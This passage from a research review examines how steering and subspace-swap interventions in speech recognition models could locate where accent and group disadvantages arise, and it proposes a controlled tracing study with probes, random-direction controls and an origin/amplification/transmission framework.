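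A second example is closer to accent. Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026), in *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, studied speech that switches between languages. Models that transcribe such speech into phonemes often replace a sound that one of the languages lacks, such as an English *r* after a French phrase. The researchers built a 15-dimensional subspace from the average hidden states of 16 languages. Setting the coordinates in this subspace to those of another language reproduced the errors in single-language speech, while the same change in a random subspace had almost no effect.

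They then repaired the errors by replacing these coordinates rather than adding a fixed vector. If *P* projects a hidden state onto the language subspace, the repair is

$$h\leftarrow h-Ph+Ph_{\text{win}},$$

where $h_{\text{win}}$ is the state that the model computes for the same frame from a two-second window of audio. This removed 36% of the interference in one phone recogniser and 58% in another, without any language label. Replacing every coordinate, not only the language ones, raised the phone error rate on single-language speech by about 1 to 3 points. The targeted repair changed it by less than 0.35 points.

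The repair did almost nothing for accented English, which is to be expected because an accent is the same in every window. A fix for gaps between groups would need another source of replacement values.

Steering with a fixed vector has also produced much larger gains than those of Bourrel and colleagues. In *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) computed accent directions from speakers reading the same sentences and added them to the 32-layer audio encoder of Qwen2-Audio. Steering worked best at layers 15 to 19. On new speakers and sentences, the word error rate fell for all eight accents. It fell from 14.26% to 10.22% for Hindi speakers and from 37.27% to 3.47% for Canadians.

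The Canadian result looks too good to come from correcting for accent. Sun and colleagues chose test recordings of which half had no errors to begin with, so the other half must have had an error rate of around 75%. Such a high rate for clearly read Canadian English suggests the model sometimes failed to transcribe at all, perhaps replying to the sentence instead. A push in any of many directions might have stopped this, but the researchers report no test with random directions. They also tried 32 layers and four strengths on the same 200 recordings per accent that they used for the final comparison. There were very few held-out speakers for the non-native accents, because the corpus has only four speakers for each first language.

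*SALSA* (2026) learns its steering vectors from examples instead of subtracting one group's average from another's. A few hundred examples substantially reduced errors. Adding more kept lowering the error rate on children's speech, but on a more varied collection the error rate rose again with larger training sets. The result for children complicates the argument about scatter, because *SALSA* also applies the same vectors to every recording. The difference between group averages may simply be a poor choice of vector.

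### A study that could follow the gap

Herron and colleagues call for experiments that alter the speech signal and find the layer at which the sounds begin to shift. Together with the results above, this suggests a design that doesn't require retraining a model. The design is still a proposal, and its details would need a pilot study.

The recordings should contain the same sentences, read by many speakers from each group with the same equipment. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) points out that in ordinary collections, groups also differ in their words, speaking style and recording channel. Software that converts one voice into another could supply closer matches, but Lin and colleagues report that conventional conversion keeps the original accent and can disturb rhythm and speaking rate. Real speakers are therefore better for studying accents. Comparing pairs of speakers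 from the same group would show how much two people differ regardless of group. The researchers should estimate directions on one set of speakers, choose layers on a second and report results on a third.

At every layer, one probe would predict the speaker's group and another would choose between two similar words, such as *water* and *waiter*. This choice is easier than transcription, so error rates at early layers would stay well below 100%, near which a gap between groups could not show. Researchers should train the word probe on equal numbers of speakers from each group. They would express a group's disadvantage as an odds ratio and also measure it on a plain spectrogram, in case it exists before the first layer.

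The next step is to swap hidden states between matched speakers. Copying all the states at a layer would be uninformative, because a speech encoder would then reproduce the donor's transcript whichever layer was chosen. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) uses full swaps of this kind between imagined and spoken speech, and in its formula the output depends only on the copied state. Copying all the frames of one word has a similar flaw, because the donor said the same word and their frames supply the right answer.

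A more useful swap exchanges only the coordinates that separate the groups. For a speaker *a* from the worse-served group and a donor *b* from the other,

$$h_a^{\ell}\leftarrow h_a^{\ell}-P_G h_a^{\ell}+P_G h_b^{\ell},$$

where $P_G$ projects onto those coordinates. Everything else about the word still comes from *a*. The two readings will differ in length, so the frames have to be aligned. *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis* (2026) handles this by swapping equal numbers of frames, counted back from the end of the word. For accents, it would be better to align each phone separately.

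Swaps should run in both directions, because if the donor's coordinates prevent errors, the worse-served speaker's should cause them. Peng and Nuchged (2026) did this with tone of voice in *Represented but Ignored*, using four models that answer questions about audio. They copied the state at the answer position between readings of similar words in different tones, such as neutral and angry. On one emotion corpus, all 16 average shifts went in the predicted direction. But when they added an "angry" vector at increasing strength, some neutral recordings were also labelled "angry". The vector pushed answers towards "angry" instead of restoring the correct ones. A tracing study should therefore count the words a swap makes wrong as well as those it corrects.

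Random directions of the same size are an essential control. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), restoring a direction with a known meaning recovered 8.0 points of lost performance in a damaged model. Restoring 22 random directions recovered 6.8 points on average, with a spread of 6.8, so the meaning of the direction may not have mattered.

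The researchers should also test a comparable change on speakers who have no disadvantage, because a change that helps every speaker equally may improve the recogniser but does not explain the gap. *Detecting the Disturbance* illustrates the need for such a comparison. Llama's answers seemed to show with up to 97.3% accuracy that someone had added a vector to its hidden states, but the same vector increased its tendency to answer "yes" just as much when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater.

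After each swap, the researchers would run both probes at every later layer and then score the transcript. For fine-tuned recognisers, they should repeat the study on several training runs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) treats a group gap from one run as a single sample and uses repeated training with different random seeds to judge when a difference is worth interpreting.

### Origin, amplification or transmission?

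A block is the origin of a disadvantage if the word is equally readable for both groups before the block and less readable for one group after it. A block amplifies an existing disadvantage if it makes the gap larger, and transmits it if the gap stays the same. A successful swap alone cannot distinguish these three cases. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) notes that a swap shows that the copied state is enough to restore the answer, but not where the problem first arose.

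Swapping the group coordinates just before a block, and separately just after it, provides the missing evidence. In the toy model at the beginning, changing the number of *livres* affected the transcript only if the change came before the block that used it. Likewise, if a block uses group information in a way that harms recognition, a swap just before it should help, but a swap just after it would be too late. The odds ratios in the table are invented and assume that later blocks change nothing. A ratio of 2.0 could mean error rates of 33% and 20%.

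| Role of the block | Disadvantage before → after the block | Disadvantage in the output after a swap just before it | Disadvantage in the output after a swap just after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 1.0 → 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Amplification | 1.5 → 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Transmission | 2.0 → 2.0 | Same as for a swap just after it | Same as for a swap just before it |

If the ratio is already 2.0 on the spectrogram, it did not originate in any of the blocks. The recordings may be noisier for one group, or that group's speech may be harder to tell apart by any method.

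The ratio might also rise at a block even though swapping the group coordinates has no effect before or after it. The block would then be losing more information about that group's words without using anything that identifies the group, which could happen if the sounds in those words vary widely. The researchers could test this by copying in the word's frames from a clearer recording by the same person. If doing this just before the block removes the errors, but copying from a typical recording by that person does not, variation between one person's recordings is a more likely cause than the group coordinates.

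A swap can also fail because later blocks rebuild what it removed, or succeed through a pathway the model does not normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) lists both among the known pitfalls of such experiments. Swapping at several consecutive blocks, as Yanuka and colleagues did, makes rebuilding harder but locates the cause less precisely. Researchers could start with a wide band of blocks and narrow it while the effect remains clearly larger than that of the random directions.
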